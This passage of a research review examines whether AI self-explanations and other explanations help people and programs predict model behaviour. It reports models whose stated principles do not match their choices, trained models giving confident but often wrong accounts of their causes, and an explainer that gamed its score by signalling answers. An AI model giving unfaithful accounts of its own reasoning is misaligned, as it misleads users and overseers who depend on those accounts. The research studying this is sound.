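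That advantage is small compared with the benefit of having any explanation. For the GPT-5 family, normalized gain was 35.9 per cent with the models' own explanations and 31.7 per cent with other models' explanations. Across the five families, other models' explanations provided between 88 and 95 per cent of the benefit of the models' own.

### The explanations that misled every predictor

Some explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. Mayne and colleagues report that the rate ranged across ten models from 5.8 per cent for Gemini 3 Flash to 15.1 per cent for Qwen 3 0.6B.

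In one moral dilemma, for example, a car kills four men if it goes straight on and four women if it swerves. GPT-5.2 chose to go straight on. Its explanation was that the numbers were equal, so it would follow the principle of not taking active measures.

Now suppose the men and women trade places, so that going straight on kills the four women. The numbers are still equal and going straight on still requires no action, so anyone who believed the explanation would predict that GPT-5.2 would go straight on again. Instead, it chose to swerve into the men. Both decisions spare the women, but the stated principle explains only the first.

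Claude Opus 4.5 behaved the same way on this question. Each model answered each version only once, so random variation could have caused one of the reversals, but it is less likely to have caused both.

Outside the dilemma, the data does not support the idea that misleading explanations mostly conceal bias. When models predicted people's incomes, misleading explanations were more common if the two people differed in education or occupation. Differences in sex, race or age had almost no effect. Mayne and colleagues think the models mainly have trouble describing how they use the facts most relevant to the task.

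### When people make the predictions

*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* includes a test with 28 volunteers. They saw a yes-or-no question, GPT-4's answer and a changed question, and predicted GPT-4's answer to the changed one. In a second round they also saw GPT-4's explanation of its original answer. The researchers changed the questions in seven ways and collected 100 predictions for each in each round:

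| How the question changed | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 wrote a new version | 56% | 54% |
| GPT-4 wrote a new version | 46% | 47% |
| Llama 3.3 wrote a new version | 58% | 58% |
| An assumption was reversed | 36% | 40% |
| Supporting facts were added | 76% | 82% |
| A key term was replaced | 76% | 80% |
| A quantity changed, such as "all" to "some" | 82% | 84% |
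| Overall | 61.4% | 63.4% |

With self-explanations, people's simulation accuracy rose by between 1 and 6 points for five kinds of question, stayed the same for one and fell for another. The abstract's claim that self-explanations "consistently improve simulation accuracy for both LLM judges and humans" therefore overstates the result for people. Later in the paper, the researchers describe the improvements more accurately as "modest and uneven".

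The overall gain amounts to about 15 more correct predictions out of 700, which could be due to chance or to practice.

The volunteers' confidence changed much more, rising from 3.21 to 4.38 on a scale from 1 to 5. Yet they still got more than a third of their predictions wrong, on questions where random guessing would be right half the time. If users respond in the same way, self-explanations could make them less likely to check a model without making them much better at predicting what it will do.

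The volunteers also wrote down their reasons, which show how explanations helped and how they misled. They did well when an explanation stated a criterion they could apply to the changed question. One explanation mentioned programmes that give free or cheaper lunches to eligible pupils, and a volunteer inferred that GPT-4 would not treat school lunch as guaranteed for many pupils.

Other explanations contained details that sounded relevant but did not determine the next answer. After reading one that compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, a volunteer expected GPT-4 to judge police officers dangerous. The researchers cite this as an example of persuasive details leading people to abandon correct predictions. Explanations also left people uncertain when the new question changed a condition that the explanation hadn't discussed.

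### Written reasons compared with highlighted evidence

Besides asking a model to explain itself, researchers can find out what influenced it by measuring the effect of parts of the input, as LIME does for classifiers. Hong and Roth compared self-explanations with this approach in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026), and also ran the test with volunteers.

The study used 1,204 pairs of questions, each pair about the same Wikipedia passage. Three small open models answered both questions in each pair. The predictor, GPT-5-mini, received the passage, the first question and the target model's answer, and the second question, with or without an explanation of the first answer. It then had to predict the target model's second answer exactly. To create the highlighted-evidence explanations, the researchers identified the sentence or word that had most influenced the first answer and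 put it into a fixed phrase, such as "The model mainly relies on the following sentences".

| Explanation | Gain in exact matches, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Chain of thought | 18.4 to 24.0 |
| Most influential sentence | 9.9 to 16.9 |
| Post-hoc explanation | 2.8 to 4.5 |
| Influential evidence, rewritten by a language model | 1.7 to 2.4 |
| Most influential word | −1.1 to 0.6 |

The ranges cover the three target models. A single influential sentence was more useful than the model's own after-the-fact justification, and far more useful than a single word. Having a language model rewrite the evidence in more fluent prose removed most of the benefit. This fits the earlier finding that people's approval of an explanation is a poor guide to its precision.

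Chains of thought did best, but most of their benefit came from information about the passage that was useful for predicting any of the models. The predictor gained 24.0 points when it used Llama 3's reasoning to predict Llama 3, and an average of 18.2 points when it used the same reasoning to predict the other two models.

Some of the reasoning may also have given away the answer to the second question. In one example, that question was when the Office of Eastern Medicine was founded. Without an explanation, the predictor guessed 1890. The chain of thought included the fact that the passage mentions only an Office of Western Medicine, and with it the predictor correctly changed its answer to "not available". Because the reasoning already covered the subject of the second question, the predictor hardly needed to infer how the model works.

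Mayne and colleagues found the opposite with Qwen 3 models. Explanations written for the user helped more than the models' reasoning, which was about five times as long. The difference in tasks is probably the cause. Long reasoning about one question on a passage has more chances to mention something that answers a second question on the same passage. But when the questions concern two patients with different records, the reader needs to know which facts matter, and those are easier to find in a short explanation.

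### Explaining unexpected behaviour

Patient records and reading questions are tidier than most conversations with a chatbot. Karvonen and colleagues looked for surprising behaviour in responses to prompts that came mostly from real users, then ran experiments to find out what caused it.

One case involved a function, randomNum(max, min), that multiplies a random number between 0 and 1 by the first value, rounds down and adds the second value. With the values 10 and 2, it produces whole numbers from 2 to 11, but Gemma 3 27B gave the range as 2 to 9 in 26 of 30 attempts. When an investigator program renamed "max" and "min" as "a" and "b", the model made this mistake only once in 30 attempts, so the original names had apparently misled it.

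The researchers turned experiments like this into prediction questions. A predictor read the original conversation and a proposed change to the prompt, and judged whether the change would greatly change how often the behaviour occurred. The correct answer was yes if the rate moved by at least 50 percentage points and no if it moved by 15 or less. The researchers left out cases in between.

To test self-explanations, researchers asked two models, Qwen3-8B and the much larger Qwen3.5-397B, why they had behaved as they did. Five language models of varying strength then predicted the two models' behavior with and without the explanations. The explanations did not improve predictions for either model.

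### Training models to explain themselves better

Developers might be able to train models to give more useful explanations. Much of the research on this uses planted hints, such as the sentence "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is (B)" in a multiple-choice question. If the model's answer changes when researchers remove the hint, the hint influenced the answer, and an accurate explanation should mention it.

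Good results on questions with planted hints may not carry over to ordinary questions. Karvonen and colleagues report that Peter Hase and Christopher Potts (2026) trained models to make their chains of thought better guides to their behaviour. The training improved results by 35 percentage points on questions with planted hints, but by only 2 points on more general benchmark questions.

Karvonen and colleagues used their own investigations to train the two Qwen models to answer "why" questions with reports that listed the causes an investigator had identified and the experiments that supported them. The trained models' explanations helped the weaker predictors but made the stronger ones worse. The explanations were confident and specific but often wrong. A strong predictor could already judge many cases well from the conversation alone, so believing an explanation was more likely to turn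 a correct prediction into a wrong one.

A separate test with hints shows how training can produce this kind of confidence. Users described a personal dispute and said who they thought was in the wrong. Before training, Qwen3-8B almost never gave the user's opinion as a reason for its answer. After training, it did so in 84 per cent of cases where the opinion had changed its answer, but also in 82 per cent of cases where it hadn't. The larger model distinguished between these cases better, citing the opinion in 61 per cent of the first and 31 per cent of the second.

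The researchers had more success when they trained models to answer yes or no to a specific question, such as whether renaming "max" and "min" would change their answer. Both models improved substantially and did about as well as Claude Opus 4.8, a stronger model that read the same conversations. But users can only ask about a cause they already suspect, whereas an open explanation could reveal one they hadn't considered.

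This experiment also gave no sign that models have special access to information about themselves. Karvonen and colleagues trained both Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B on the same data about Qwen3-8B, and did the same with data about Llama 3.1 8B. Each model predicted the other as well as the other predicted itself. The small advantage that Mayne and colleagues found may depend on the task, or on the fact that they tested written explanations instead of yes-or-no predictions.

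### Why the results disagree

Karvonen and colleagues suggest that their results differ from the positive results because the tasks differ. Patient records all have the same fields, as do the census records on which feature weights helped students most. A long conversation has no fixed list of features, and the model's behaviour may depend on a detail as easy to overlook as a variable's name.

The choice of behaviour also matters. Karvonen and colleagues chose responses that seemed odd, whose causes an ordinary explanation is especially likely to miss. Three tools that read a model's internal activity also failed to improve predictions in their tests, so the difficulty is not limited to self-explanations.

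The benefit of explanations varied widely even among tasks with fixed choices. In Mayne and colleagues' study, the average normalized gain was 43 per cent for diabetes cases but only 6 per cent for moral dilemmas. Gemma 3 12B's explanations of its moral choices made predictions worse, with a normalized gain of −30 per cent.

The strength of the predictor is another likely cause. In the same study, explanations raised fidelity by 11 to 12 points for the three weaker predictors, but by only about 5 points for the two stronger ones. When a model's answer stayed the same from one case to the next, the weaker predictors wrongly predicted a change 30 to 39 per cent of the time. Explanations roughly halved that error, which accounts for part of the gain. A predictor that made the error less often would have had less room to improve.

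Many of the 28 volunteers started by assuming that GPT-4 would give the same answer to the changed question, which worked well when the change was small. But without explanations, the volunteers were right only 61 per cent of the time, so they had plenty of room to improve. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* used language models in place of volunteers. The models gained about 15 to 30 points on average with explanations, but it is a separate question whether they can stand in for people.

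The difficulty of a test also depends on how the inputs are changed. The volunteers gained 6 points when the researchers added facts to a question and nothing on average when language models wrote the new versions. In Karvonen and colleagues' test, an investigator had considered every proposed change promising enough to try, including those that turned out to make no difference, so the predictor has to tell the real cause from other plausible ones. Fame and list position were both reasonable guesses about why a model would pick *Phineas and Ferb*, and the model's own reasoning supported the wrong one.

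## Replacing the human predictor with a program

Language models made all the predictions in Mayne and colleagues' study of self-explanations. Such automated predictors are far cheaper than people. *Evaluating Explainable AI* collected roughly 2,000 responses from people, which were too few to tell most of the explanation methods apart. *ConSim* (Poché, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) collected roughly 490,000 predictions from GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, for about $7.

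Automated predictors also let researchers improve an explanation by trial and error. Researchers can test thousands of slightly different versions on a program that starts from the same state each time, which they can't do with a person.

Researchers can train a new model, called a student, on examples of the target system's behaviour. Or they can put the examples in a prompt and ask an existing language model to predict what the system will do next.

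### Training a student on explained examples

*Evaluating Explanations* (Pruthi, Bansal and colleagues, 2020) compares the student method to university admissions. Applicants can study past applications and decisions to work out what the admissions committee wants. If the committee also explains those decisions, and applicants then predict new ones more accurately, the explanations were useful.

In the experiments, a text classifier replaces the committee and a student model replaces the applicant. Two copies of the student train on the same texts and the classifier's outputs for them, but only one copy receives explanations. Both then predict the classifier's outputs for new texts, without explanations. The value of the explanations is the simulatability gain, here the difference between the two students' fidelity. If the students also saw explanations during the test, the explanations could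 encode the answers. For example, an explanation method could highlight the first word of a text whenever the output is negative and the second word whenever it is positive. A student could then score perfectly without learning anything about the classifier.

Another way to cheat would be to list all the classifier's internal numbers as the "explanation" for the student to copy. Pruthi and colleagues therefore allowed only formats that people can understand, such as highlighted words, and tried students with different designs.

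The researchers compared two ways of training a student to use the highlights, on 600 film reviews that human experts had labelled and highlighted. In one, training pushes the student's attention weights, which set how much each word influences the result, towards the highlighted words. In the other, the student learns to predict both the output and which words are highlighted. The first method raised the student's accuracy at predicting the experts' labels from 75.5 to 81.5 per cent, while with the second it was 75.2. Both methods used the same explanations, so a student's score depends partly on how its designers train it to use them.

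The researchers then compared seven automatic ways of highlighting words. Attention weights and integrated gradients were the most useful, while LIME and the simplest gradient method were the least. Integrated gradients adds up a word's effect on the output as the input changes gradually from blank to the real text. Different students produced moderately to highly similar rankings, so the results don't depend entirely on one student's design, though people might still rank the methods differently.

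*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) used student models to compare three kinds of highlighting: single words, pairs of words and pairs of phrases. The classifiers judged whether one text supports another, so a pair might link "the most populous county in the USA" in a claim to "Los Angeles County" in the evidence. Pairs of phrases helped the student models most in 9 of 12 comparisons. The largest gain was 7.9 points of F1, an accuracy measure that accounts for both missed cases and false alarms.

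These students saw explanations during the test as well as in training, so some of the gain may be leakage. Sun considers showing highlights during the test safe because they add no information to the text, but the example of highlighting the first or second word shows that they can add information. Highlighting phrases did best on most measures, but highlighting single words did better on some, so Sun suggests combining different kinds of highlighting in future work.

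### Training the explanations as well

Once a program can measure how much an explanation helps a student, it can also search for a more helpful one. In *Learning to Scaffold*, Fernandes, Treviso and colleagues (2022) train an explainer, the program that produces the explanations, alongside the student.

Suppose an explainer for the loan classifier marks income and age as equally important. A student trains on the marked records and then predicts the classifier's new decisions. If the student would have made fewer errors with more emphasis on income, the training program shifts the emphasis, perhaps to 60 per cent income and 40 per cent age. The student then trains further, while the classifier stays the same throughout.

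The student's training minimizes:

L_sim(S(x), f(x)) + β · L_expl(e_S(x), e_φ(x))

Here S(x) is the student's prediction for input x, f(x) is the target system's output, and L_sim measures how far apart they are. The explainer produces the explanation e_φ(x), where φ stands for its adjustable settings, and e_S(x) is a similar explanation extracted from the student. L_expl measures how much the two explanations differ, and β sets how much that difference counts.

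Training alternates between two steps:

- **Inner step:** adjust the student to reduce the whole expression on the explained examples.
- **Outer step:** adjust φ to reduce L_sim alone on other examples, which the student sees without explanations.

The outer step is difficult because φ affects the student's predictions only through what the student learned. The program has to calculate how a small change in the explanations would have changed that learning. Doing this for a full training run would take too much computation, so Fernandes and colleagues alternate single inner and outer steps without restarting the student.

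Their explainer highlights words using the target system's attention heads, the parts of the network that calculate attention weights. It learns how much to count each head, and many end up counting for nothing. The table shows students' fidelity to a classifier of film reviews, as the median of five training runs:

| Explanations in training | 500 reviews | 1,000 reviews | 2,000 reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
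| None | 81.7% | 83.4% | 84.8% |
| Integrated gradients | 83.0% | 81.8% | 84.2% |
| Attention, all heads counted equally | 83.0% | 85.7% | 90.1% |
| Attention, learned weights | 91.5% | 92.6% | 92.8% |

The learned explanations did best at every size, and students needed far fewer reviews with them to reach the same fidelity. But the classifier labelled 91 per cent of the reviews correctly, so a student that always gave the true answer would have agreed with it 91 per cent of the time. The explanations may mainly have taught students to recognise a favourable review, and little about the classifier's peculiarities.

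Gains were smaller for a photo classifier. Learned explanations raised fidelity from 81.2 to 83.1 per cent with 2,250 training photos, and from 85.2 to 86.0 per cent with 9,000.

Integrated gradients was one of the best methods in Pruthi and colleagues' experiments, but in Fernandes and colleagues' experiments it made students slightly worse with 1,000 or 2,000 reviews. The two studies used different classifiers and students. Fernandes and colleagues' students always learned by matching explanations from their own attention heads to the explanations they were given, which may favour given explanations that also come from attention heads.

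The study's three human volunteers judged explanations but did not predict the classifier's output. They saw a picture with four explanations of the classifier's label and ranked them by how closely each matched the way they would explain a similar decision. The learned explanations ranked first, which shows that the volunteers found them natural. But *Do Models Explain Themselves?* found that explanations people considered more plausible were no better for predicting what the model would do.

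### Prompting a language model

Unlike a student model, which has to learn its task from examples, a language model can work from a description of the task and a few examples in its prompt. ConSim uses this approach to test concept-based explanations, which describe a network's internal activity through groups of words. For a classifier that infers people's occupations from their biographies, an explanation might list the concept "D.D.S., Dentistry, teeth" as evidence for "dentist".

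The test has three phases. In the initial phase, the language model reads a description of the task and may also see which concepts matter for each class. In the learning phase, it sees 20 texts with the classifier's outputs, sometimes with the concepts that contributed to each output. In the evaluation phase, it predicts the classifier's outputs for 20 new texts without explanations, and its score is its fidelity on those texts. The classifier labels half of the 40 texts correctly, which lowers the score the language model can get by just giving the true answers.

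Poché and colleagues ran this test in 24,560 settings, with different data sets, classifiers, explanation methods and prompts. They treated each setting as a vote between methods because scores from different settings aren't comparable. Non-negative matrix factorization won overall, but the votes show only how often one method beat another, not by how much.

A language model that sees a surgeon's biography and the options "surgeon" and "dentist" can classify the text without using the explanation. In some prompts, the researchers therefore replaced the class names with labels such as "Class_0" and "Class_1", so that the model would have to work out what each label meant from the examples and explanations.

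An earlier automated benchmark, *ALMANACS* (2023), tested whether four kinds of explanation improved predictions of how two language models, Vicuna-7B and a version of Flan-Alpaca, would behave. The explanations were counterfactuals, the models' written reasons, attention weights and integrated gradients. Averaged over all topics, none improved predictions. Mayne and colleagues later found that written reasons improved predictions for all 18 newer models they tested, so the earlier result does not hold for language models in general.

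When explanations don't help an automated predictor, the scores alone can't show whether the explanations contain nothing useful or the predictor isn't using them.

### Ignoring the explanation and still scoring 0.7

*Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026), a replication of ConSim, suggests that automated predictors often make little use of explanations. It tested four language models as predictors (Qwen-3.5-9B, Gemma-4-12B, Phi-4 and Llama-3.1-8B) on six data sets. The explanations were concepts, LIME's word weights, and reasons written by another language model.

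The concept methods ranked in broadly the same order as they had originally. But when the class names were visible, the best method beat its rivals by only 0.013 to 0.018 on average, though it won 60 to 66 per cent of the comparisons. For three of the predictors, concepts generally raised scores by 1 to 3 points over the same prompt without explanations, and written reasons made no reliable difference. For Llama, the weakest predictor, average scores fell with every kind of explanation.

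The researchers also tried prompts that contained only the task description and the class names, without explanations or examples of the classifier's behaviour. The predictor still scored above 0.7 on several data sets.

This is more surprising than it may seem, because the classifier was wrong about half of the texts. A predictor that always gave the true answer would score 0.5. Let a be the share of the classifier's correct outputs that the predictor matches, and e the share of its errors that the predictor matches. Then:

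score = 0.5a + 0.5e

If a predictor scores 0.7, then e = 1.4 − a, where a is the share of correct outputs it matches and e is the share of errors it matches. Since a cannot be more than 1, e must be at least 0.4. In a test of 100 texts, with 50 correct outputs and 50 errors, the predictor needs 70 matches. If it matched all 50 correct outputs, it would still have to match 20 of the errors. If it matched only 45 of the correct outputs, it would have to match 25 of the errors.

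The predictor had no information about this particular classifier, so it must have made many of the same mistakes independently. Perhaps both programs mistake a surgeon's biography for a physician's because it reads like one, or the label recorded as correct is wrong. Either way, the predictor is doing something like projection, and it scores well because its own answers resemble the classifier's.

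The same habit gave poor results on IMDB film reviews. With only the class names, every predictor matched the true labels more than 90 per cent of the time. But across all the prompts, the predictors matched the classifier only 45 to 53 per cent of the time, which is about chance.

Adding examples or explanations often left the predictions unchanged, with 77 to 90 per cent the same across the different prompts. The content of the explanations also made little difference. For biographies of dentists, physicians and surgeons, one method's main concept for "dentist" consisted of words such as "Scholarship", "Professor" and "Faculty", which counted against the class, while another's consisted of terms such as "D.D.S., Dentistry, teeth", which counted in favour. Yet both methods had an average score of 0.712.

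Explicitly telling the predictor to reproduce the classifier's output, even when its own answer differed, generally lowered the scores. Explanations helped most with emotions that are easy to confuse, such as anger and annoyance, where the predictor's own answers were less reliable.

Poché and colleagues conclude that the predictors probably relied mainly on what they had already learned about the task. They add that unchanged answers do not prove that explanations went unused, since a predictor could use an explanation and still reach the same answer.

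### An explanation that only names the class

Hiding the class names should prevent this shortcut, but it introduces another. To demonstrate it, the researchers invented an explanation with no information about how the classifier works. Each class's only "concept" was its own name, so the explanation for an output of "surgeon" would be "surgeon".

This explanation made almost no difference when the class names were visible, where the average score differed by only 0.002 from the score without explanations. When the names were hidden, it beat every real method, scoring on average 0.022 higher than the best of them and 0.138 higher than no explanation.

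It won because it stated that Class_0 meant "surgeon", so the predictor could classify each biography itself and translate its answer into the hidden label. Some prompts contained no examples, so without an explanation the predictor could only guess what the labels meant. Those prompts probably account for much of the 0.138.

The explanation reveals the code in which the predictor must answer, whereas ordinary leakage reveals the answer to a particular question. Deleting the class names from real explanations would not fully fix this, since "teeth" and "Dentistry" identify the dentist almost as well. A real method may therefore rank highly because its concepts make the hidden names easy to guess, even if they reveal little about the classifier.

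The researchers recommend including this kind of explanation as a baseline whenever class names are hidden. If a method can't beat it, there is no evidence that the method conveys more than the names. They also recommend testing more of the classifier's errors, using unfamiliar or difficult tasks, and reporting effect sizes as well as statistical significance. Because Llama's results differed from those of the other predictors, they advise using several predictors, reporting each one's results separately, and favouring the more capable ones.

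The predictors tested had at most 15 billion parameters and answered without first writing out their reasoning, so larger models might make better use of explanations. The data sets were also public and well known, so they were probably in the predictors' training data. This lets a predictor rely on its own answers more easily than it could with a company's private records.

### What a program's score says about people

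A program can show that an explanation contains useful information, but people may be unable to extract it. In Chandrasekaran and colleagues' study of a system that answered questions about pictures, a program could use heat maps to predict the system's failures, but the same kind of map did not help people predict them.

A program and a human user may predict a system differently partly because their prior knowledge differs. A language model trained on medical text can recognise "D.D.S." in an explanation as a dental qualification, while a user may need the term explained. A user may also have knowledge that the program lacks, such as how a lender's local customers earn their money. Both may predict that the system will answer as they would, but their own answers will differ.

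Human and program predictors also differ in how much they must remember. In ConSim, the learning examples and their explanations stay in the prompt while the language model predicts, whereas the undergraduates in *Evaluating Explainable AI* had to rely on memory in the forward test. Student models must learn from their examples, but they may train on hundreds or thousands, far more than a person would study.

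People also have limited attention, so a fuller explanation may raise a program's score but lower a person's. The eight coefficients made people worse at predicting the apartment formula's prices, but a program could easily apply them. Presentation also affects how well language models predict. In the replication, scores rose significantly for eight of ten kinds of prompt when the researchers put related information together, described importance in words and asked for one prediction at a time. The same layout may not be the best one for people.

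Direct comparisons give limited support for replacing people with programs. Hong and Roth found that a language model judge agreed with people only about 60 per cent of the time, and that explanations helped their language models far more than they helped their volunteers. ConSim cites a 2024 study by De Bona and colleagues in which language models' results correlated with those of people. Sun cites Pruthi and colleagues for a strong correlation with human studies, but Pruthi and colleagues describe their method as not relying on experiments with people.

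In the replication, Qwen, Gemma and Phi-4 gave the same answer about 85 per cent of the time. This is not evidence that people would agree with them, because models trained on similar text can easily share habits, including ignoring explanations.

A high rate of agreement between a program and people may not show whether a better explanation would help people. For example, if a person and a program both ignore the explanation and always give the true answer, they will agree on every question, with or without the explanation.

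A validation study would therefore have to compare how much explanations improve predictions by people and by programs. Both would predict the same system on the same inputs, with and without each of several explanations. If the program is to replace people in choosing between explanations, the ones that help it most should also help people most. To show whether the program can distinguish between them, the study should include an explanation known to help people, one known not to, and one that merely names the class.

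Such a study would need large effects or a great many people. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise in people's fidelity from 65 to 67 per cent, researchers would need about 8,800 independent answers in each condition. Most of the gains in the replication were about this size, so checking them against people would cost much of the money that automated predictors save. A more practical approach would be to use programs to find explanations with large gains and then test those on people. Poché and colleagues similarly see their method as an approximation that can justify later human studies, and *ALMANACS* calls human evaluations "the gold standard".

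Explanations trained against a program need a separate test with people, even if the program has already passed a validation study with ordinary explanations. Training favors whatever raises the program's score, including features that have no effect on people. Fernandes and colleagues mention earlier work in which an explainer trained this way sometimes learned to signal the answer by selecting only punctuation or very common words. Their own method prevents this by withholding explanations during the test, but its explanations still work by changing a student model's attention weights. To find out whether people also learn from them, researchers could show volunteers the same highlighted reviews, take the reviews away, and ask what the classifier will do with new ones.

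## What a good prediction score shows about understanding and decisions

Suppose the volunteers who studied highlighted reviews correctly predict what the classifier will do with nine out of ten new reviews. This score doesn't measure whether they understand the classifier or whether they will make good decisions with its help, so the developer would need separate evidence for each.

### Why a prediction score is worth having

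Users need to anticipate what a system will do to plan around it, whether or not they can describe it well. Prediction tests measure this ability directly and objectively, and they can show people that they don't understand a system they thought they understood.

A high score also limits how wrong the loan officer is likely to be, provided the researcher picks the test applicants at random. If she makes errors at a rate e, her chance of getting n predictions right in a row is:

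(1 − e)ⁿ

If her error rate were 10 per cent, she would have only about a 4 per cent chance of predicting all 30 applicants' results correctly. A perfect score is therefore good evidence that she would be wrong about fewer than one in ten. But the calculation applies only to applicants from the same population as those in the test.

### Two rules with the same perfect score

Suppose ten people apply at a branch where older customers earn more. Their incomes are 5, 15, 25 and so on up to 95. The four refused applicants are 22, 27, 33 and 41 years old, and the six approved ones are 46, 50, 54, 58, 61 and 64. The officer now knows that the classifier approves incomes of at least 40. Her colleague thinks it approves everyone aged 45 or over. Both predict all ten decisions correctly, so both have a fidelity of 1.

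They then move to a branch near a university. Six of the next ten applicants fit the old pattern, but two are engineers in their twenties with incomes above 60, and two are pensioners with incomes below 30. The officer still predicts every decision, while her colleague's fidelity falls to 0.6.

The first test could not have revealed the difference, because two people's scores can differ only where their predictions do. If p and q are their predictions:

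|fidelity of p − fidelity of q| ≤ (1/n) · Σᵢ 1[p(xᵢ) ≠ q(xᵢ)]

The right-hand side is the share of test inputs on which they disagree. It is 0 at the first branch, no matter how many applicants of that kind the researcher adds, and it is 0.4 at the second.

The same thing can happen with images. One person may think the husky-and-wolf classifier recognises the animals, while another knows that it relies on the background. They will make the same predictions as long as each animal appears in its usual setting.

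To tell two mental models apart, a researcher should therefore include inputs for which the models lead to different predictions, such as the young engineers. The researcher has to think of both models in advance, and, as with balanced tests, the score will not show how often the user would be right at work.

### What a system does and how it works

Philosophers distinguish between functional understanding, which is knowing what a thing does, and mechanistic understanding, which is knowing how it works. A driver knows that pressing the brake slows the car. A mechanic also knows that the pedal pushes fluid through pipes to the wheels. Both make the same predictions when the brakes work normally, but only the mechanic can predict what will happen if a pipe leaks.

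Prediction tests measure functional understanding. They provide evidence of mechanistic understanding only if they include unusual cases, like the leaking pipe, where knowing the mechanism changes the prediction.

A low score doesn't prove that someone lacks mechanistic understanding, either. The people who predicted apartment prices badly from all eight coefficients may have understood the formula but found the arithmetic too hard.

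How much this matters depends on what the person has to do. The colleague with the age rule can predict the classifier's decisions at the first branch as well as anyone. But if a refused 33-year-old asks her for advice, she will tell him to come back in twelve years, although he actually needs a higher income. An engineer repairing the classifier, or an auditor checking whether it discriminates by age, would also need to know more than its usual outputs.

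### Predicting an AI and deciding with its help

Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, tested whether results from a prediction task carry over to decisions. They call prediction a proxy task because it stands in for the real job people would do with the system.

In both online experiments, people saw 24 pictures of plates of food. A simulated AI judged whether fat made up at least a certain percentage of the nutrients on each plate, and it was right 75 per cent of the time. For half the pictures, the explanation showed four other plates the AI considered similar. For the other half, it listed the main ingredients the AI had recognised.

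In the prediction experiment, 183 people saw the true fat content of each plate and said what the AI would decide. In the decision experiment, 102 people judged the plates themselves. Of these, 65 saw the AI's recommendations with explanations, 19 saw the recommendations alone, and 18 had no help.

| Measure | Similar plates | Lists of ingredients |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy at predicting the AI | 64% | 64% |
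| Preferred by, in the prediction experiment | 62% | 38% |
| Accuracy of decisions when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Accuracy of decisions when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |
| Preferred by, in the decision experiment | 37% | 63% |

Neither explanation did better in the prediction task, but people making decisions caught significantly more of the AI's errors when they saw similar plates (p = 0.01). A developer who looked only at prediction accuracy would have missed this difference. The experiments don't show that good predictions lead to bad decisions, because neither explanation led to better predictions than the other.

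A developer who relied on people's preferences could also have chosen the less useful explanation. People in the decision experiment preferred and trusted the lists of ingredients, although they caught fewer errors with them. People in the prediction experiment happened to prefer the more useful explanation.

Buçinca and colleagues think attention explains the reversal. People in the prediction experiment had to study the explanations to do the task, and they found the lists more demanding. People in the decision experiment could accept a recommendation without studying the explanation, and may have done so more often when the explanation looked like hard work. In a follow-up, 11 people did the decision task while thinking aloud, which probably made them pay more attention. Eight of them preferred the similar plates, as most people had in the prediction experiment, but the group was very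 small.

The two tasks also required different knowledge. In the decision experiment, people could already see the AI's answer, so they only needed to judge whether it was right. A test of whether they knew the AI's error boundary would have matched that task more closely than a test of whether they could predict its answers.

The prediction task was also a weak test of people's mental models. Participants predicted the AI's decision about the same plate the explanation described, so they could use the explanation without learning anything general about the AI. Someone who ignored the explanations and always predicted that the AI would answer correctly would have scored 75 per cent, 11 points more than the participants did.

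Even the difference in catching errors had little effect on overall accuracy. The AI alone would have got 75 per cent of decisions right. At that rate, the percentages in the table work out at an overall accuracy of about 74 per cent for people shown similar plates and 73 per cent for people shown lists. People who saw recommendations without explanations got 68 per cent right, and people without any help got 46 per cent.

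A prediction test can still be valid for a narrower purpose. For a pedestrian in front of a driverless car, predicting what the car will do is the real task. A prediction test can also help developers reject a poor explanation with little effort, since people who can't use it when they are concentrating are unlikely to use it when they are busy. If people predict well but decide badly, the developer has reason to change how people work with the system before changing the explanation. Buçinca and colleagues cite an experiment by Green and Chen in which people made the best decisions when they had to make a preliminary decision before seeing the recommendation.

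Buçinca and colleagues accept that realistic experiments are expensive, and they call for cheaper methods that correctly predict how well a system will work in use. To validate a prediction test for this purpose, researchers would have to compare many explanations, rather than only two, in both the prediction task and the decision task and check whether the rankings agree.

### Learning when the system is wrong

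Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond Accuracy*, distinguish a mental model of how a system works from one of when it makes mistakes. They studied the second kind with a game in which an AI called Marvin classifies objects on an assembly line as defective or not. For each object, the player can accept Marvin's answer or press a button that computes the correct one. Accepting earns 4 cents if Marvin is right and costs 16 cents if Marvin is wrong, while computing the answer earns nothing.

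The game generates the rule for defective objects at random, so players can't judge the objects for themselves. This rules out projection, and players can earn money only by learning which objects Marvin gets wrong. If p is the probability that Marvin is right about an object, the expected value of accepting, in cents, is:

4p − 16(1 − p)

A player can expect to gain by accepting Marvin's recommendation only if p, the probability that it is right, is more than 0.8. If Marvin is right about 80 of every 100 objects, a player who always accepts can expect to earn nothing, the same as one who always computes. A player who knows exactly which 20 objects Marvin gets wrong will earn $3.20 per 100 objects.

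Players learned from experience. In one game, Marvin was wrong about every small circle. The player first learned to override Marvin on small red circles, then lost money on small blue ones, and eventually realised that colour made no difference. Most of the player's wrong decisions came before round 45.

Players learned simple error boundaries more easily. They earned more when one combination of features, such as red and square, described all of Marvin's errors than when it took two separate combinations. They generally earned less when the objects had more visible features, probably because players had more possible rules to consider. But for a given number of features, adding a condition to a single combination tended to raise earnings. Bansal and colleagues suggest that the extra condition made the errors more specific, so a rule's length alone does not show how hard it is to use.

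The researchers also made Marvin's errors less predictable. In some games, Marvin was always right about objects outside a certain group and wrong about only 70 or 85 per cent of those inside it. More players chose correctly as these games went on, although the unpredictable errors made it harder for them to trust Marvin. In another game, Marvin was wrong about 85 per cent of the objects inside the group and 15 per cent of those outside it, and about half the players chose correctly throughout.

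The payoffs may explain some of this last result. When Marvin is right about 85 per cent of the objects outside the group, accepting an answer about one of them earns an average of only 4 × 0.85 − 16 × 0.15 = 1 cent, compared with 4 cents when Marvin is always right about them. Players who had learned the pattern would gain little from using it, so cautious ones might still have computed every answer.

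Since players' earnings depended on when they accepted or overrode Marvin's answers, these experiments connect mental models to decisions more closely than a prediction test does. They show that one system can be more useful to people than another with the same accuracy. But the researchers hired only 25 workers for each condition and excluded the lowest-scoring quarter to remove people who weren't trying. This may also have removed people who tried but couldn't learn the pattern, so the results could make learning look easier than it is.

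### When an update changes the errors

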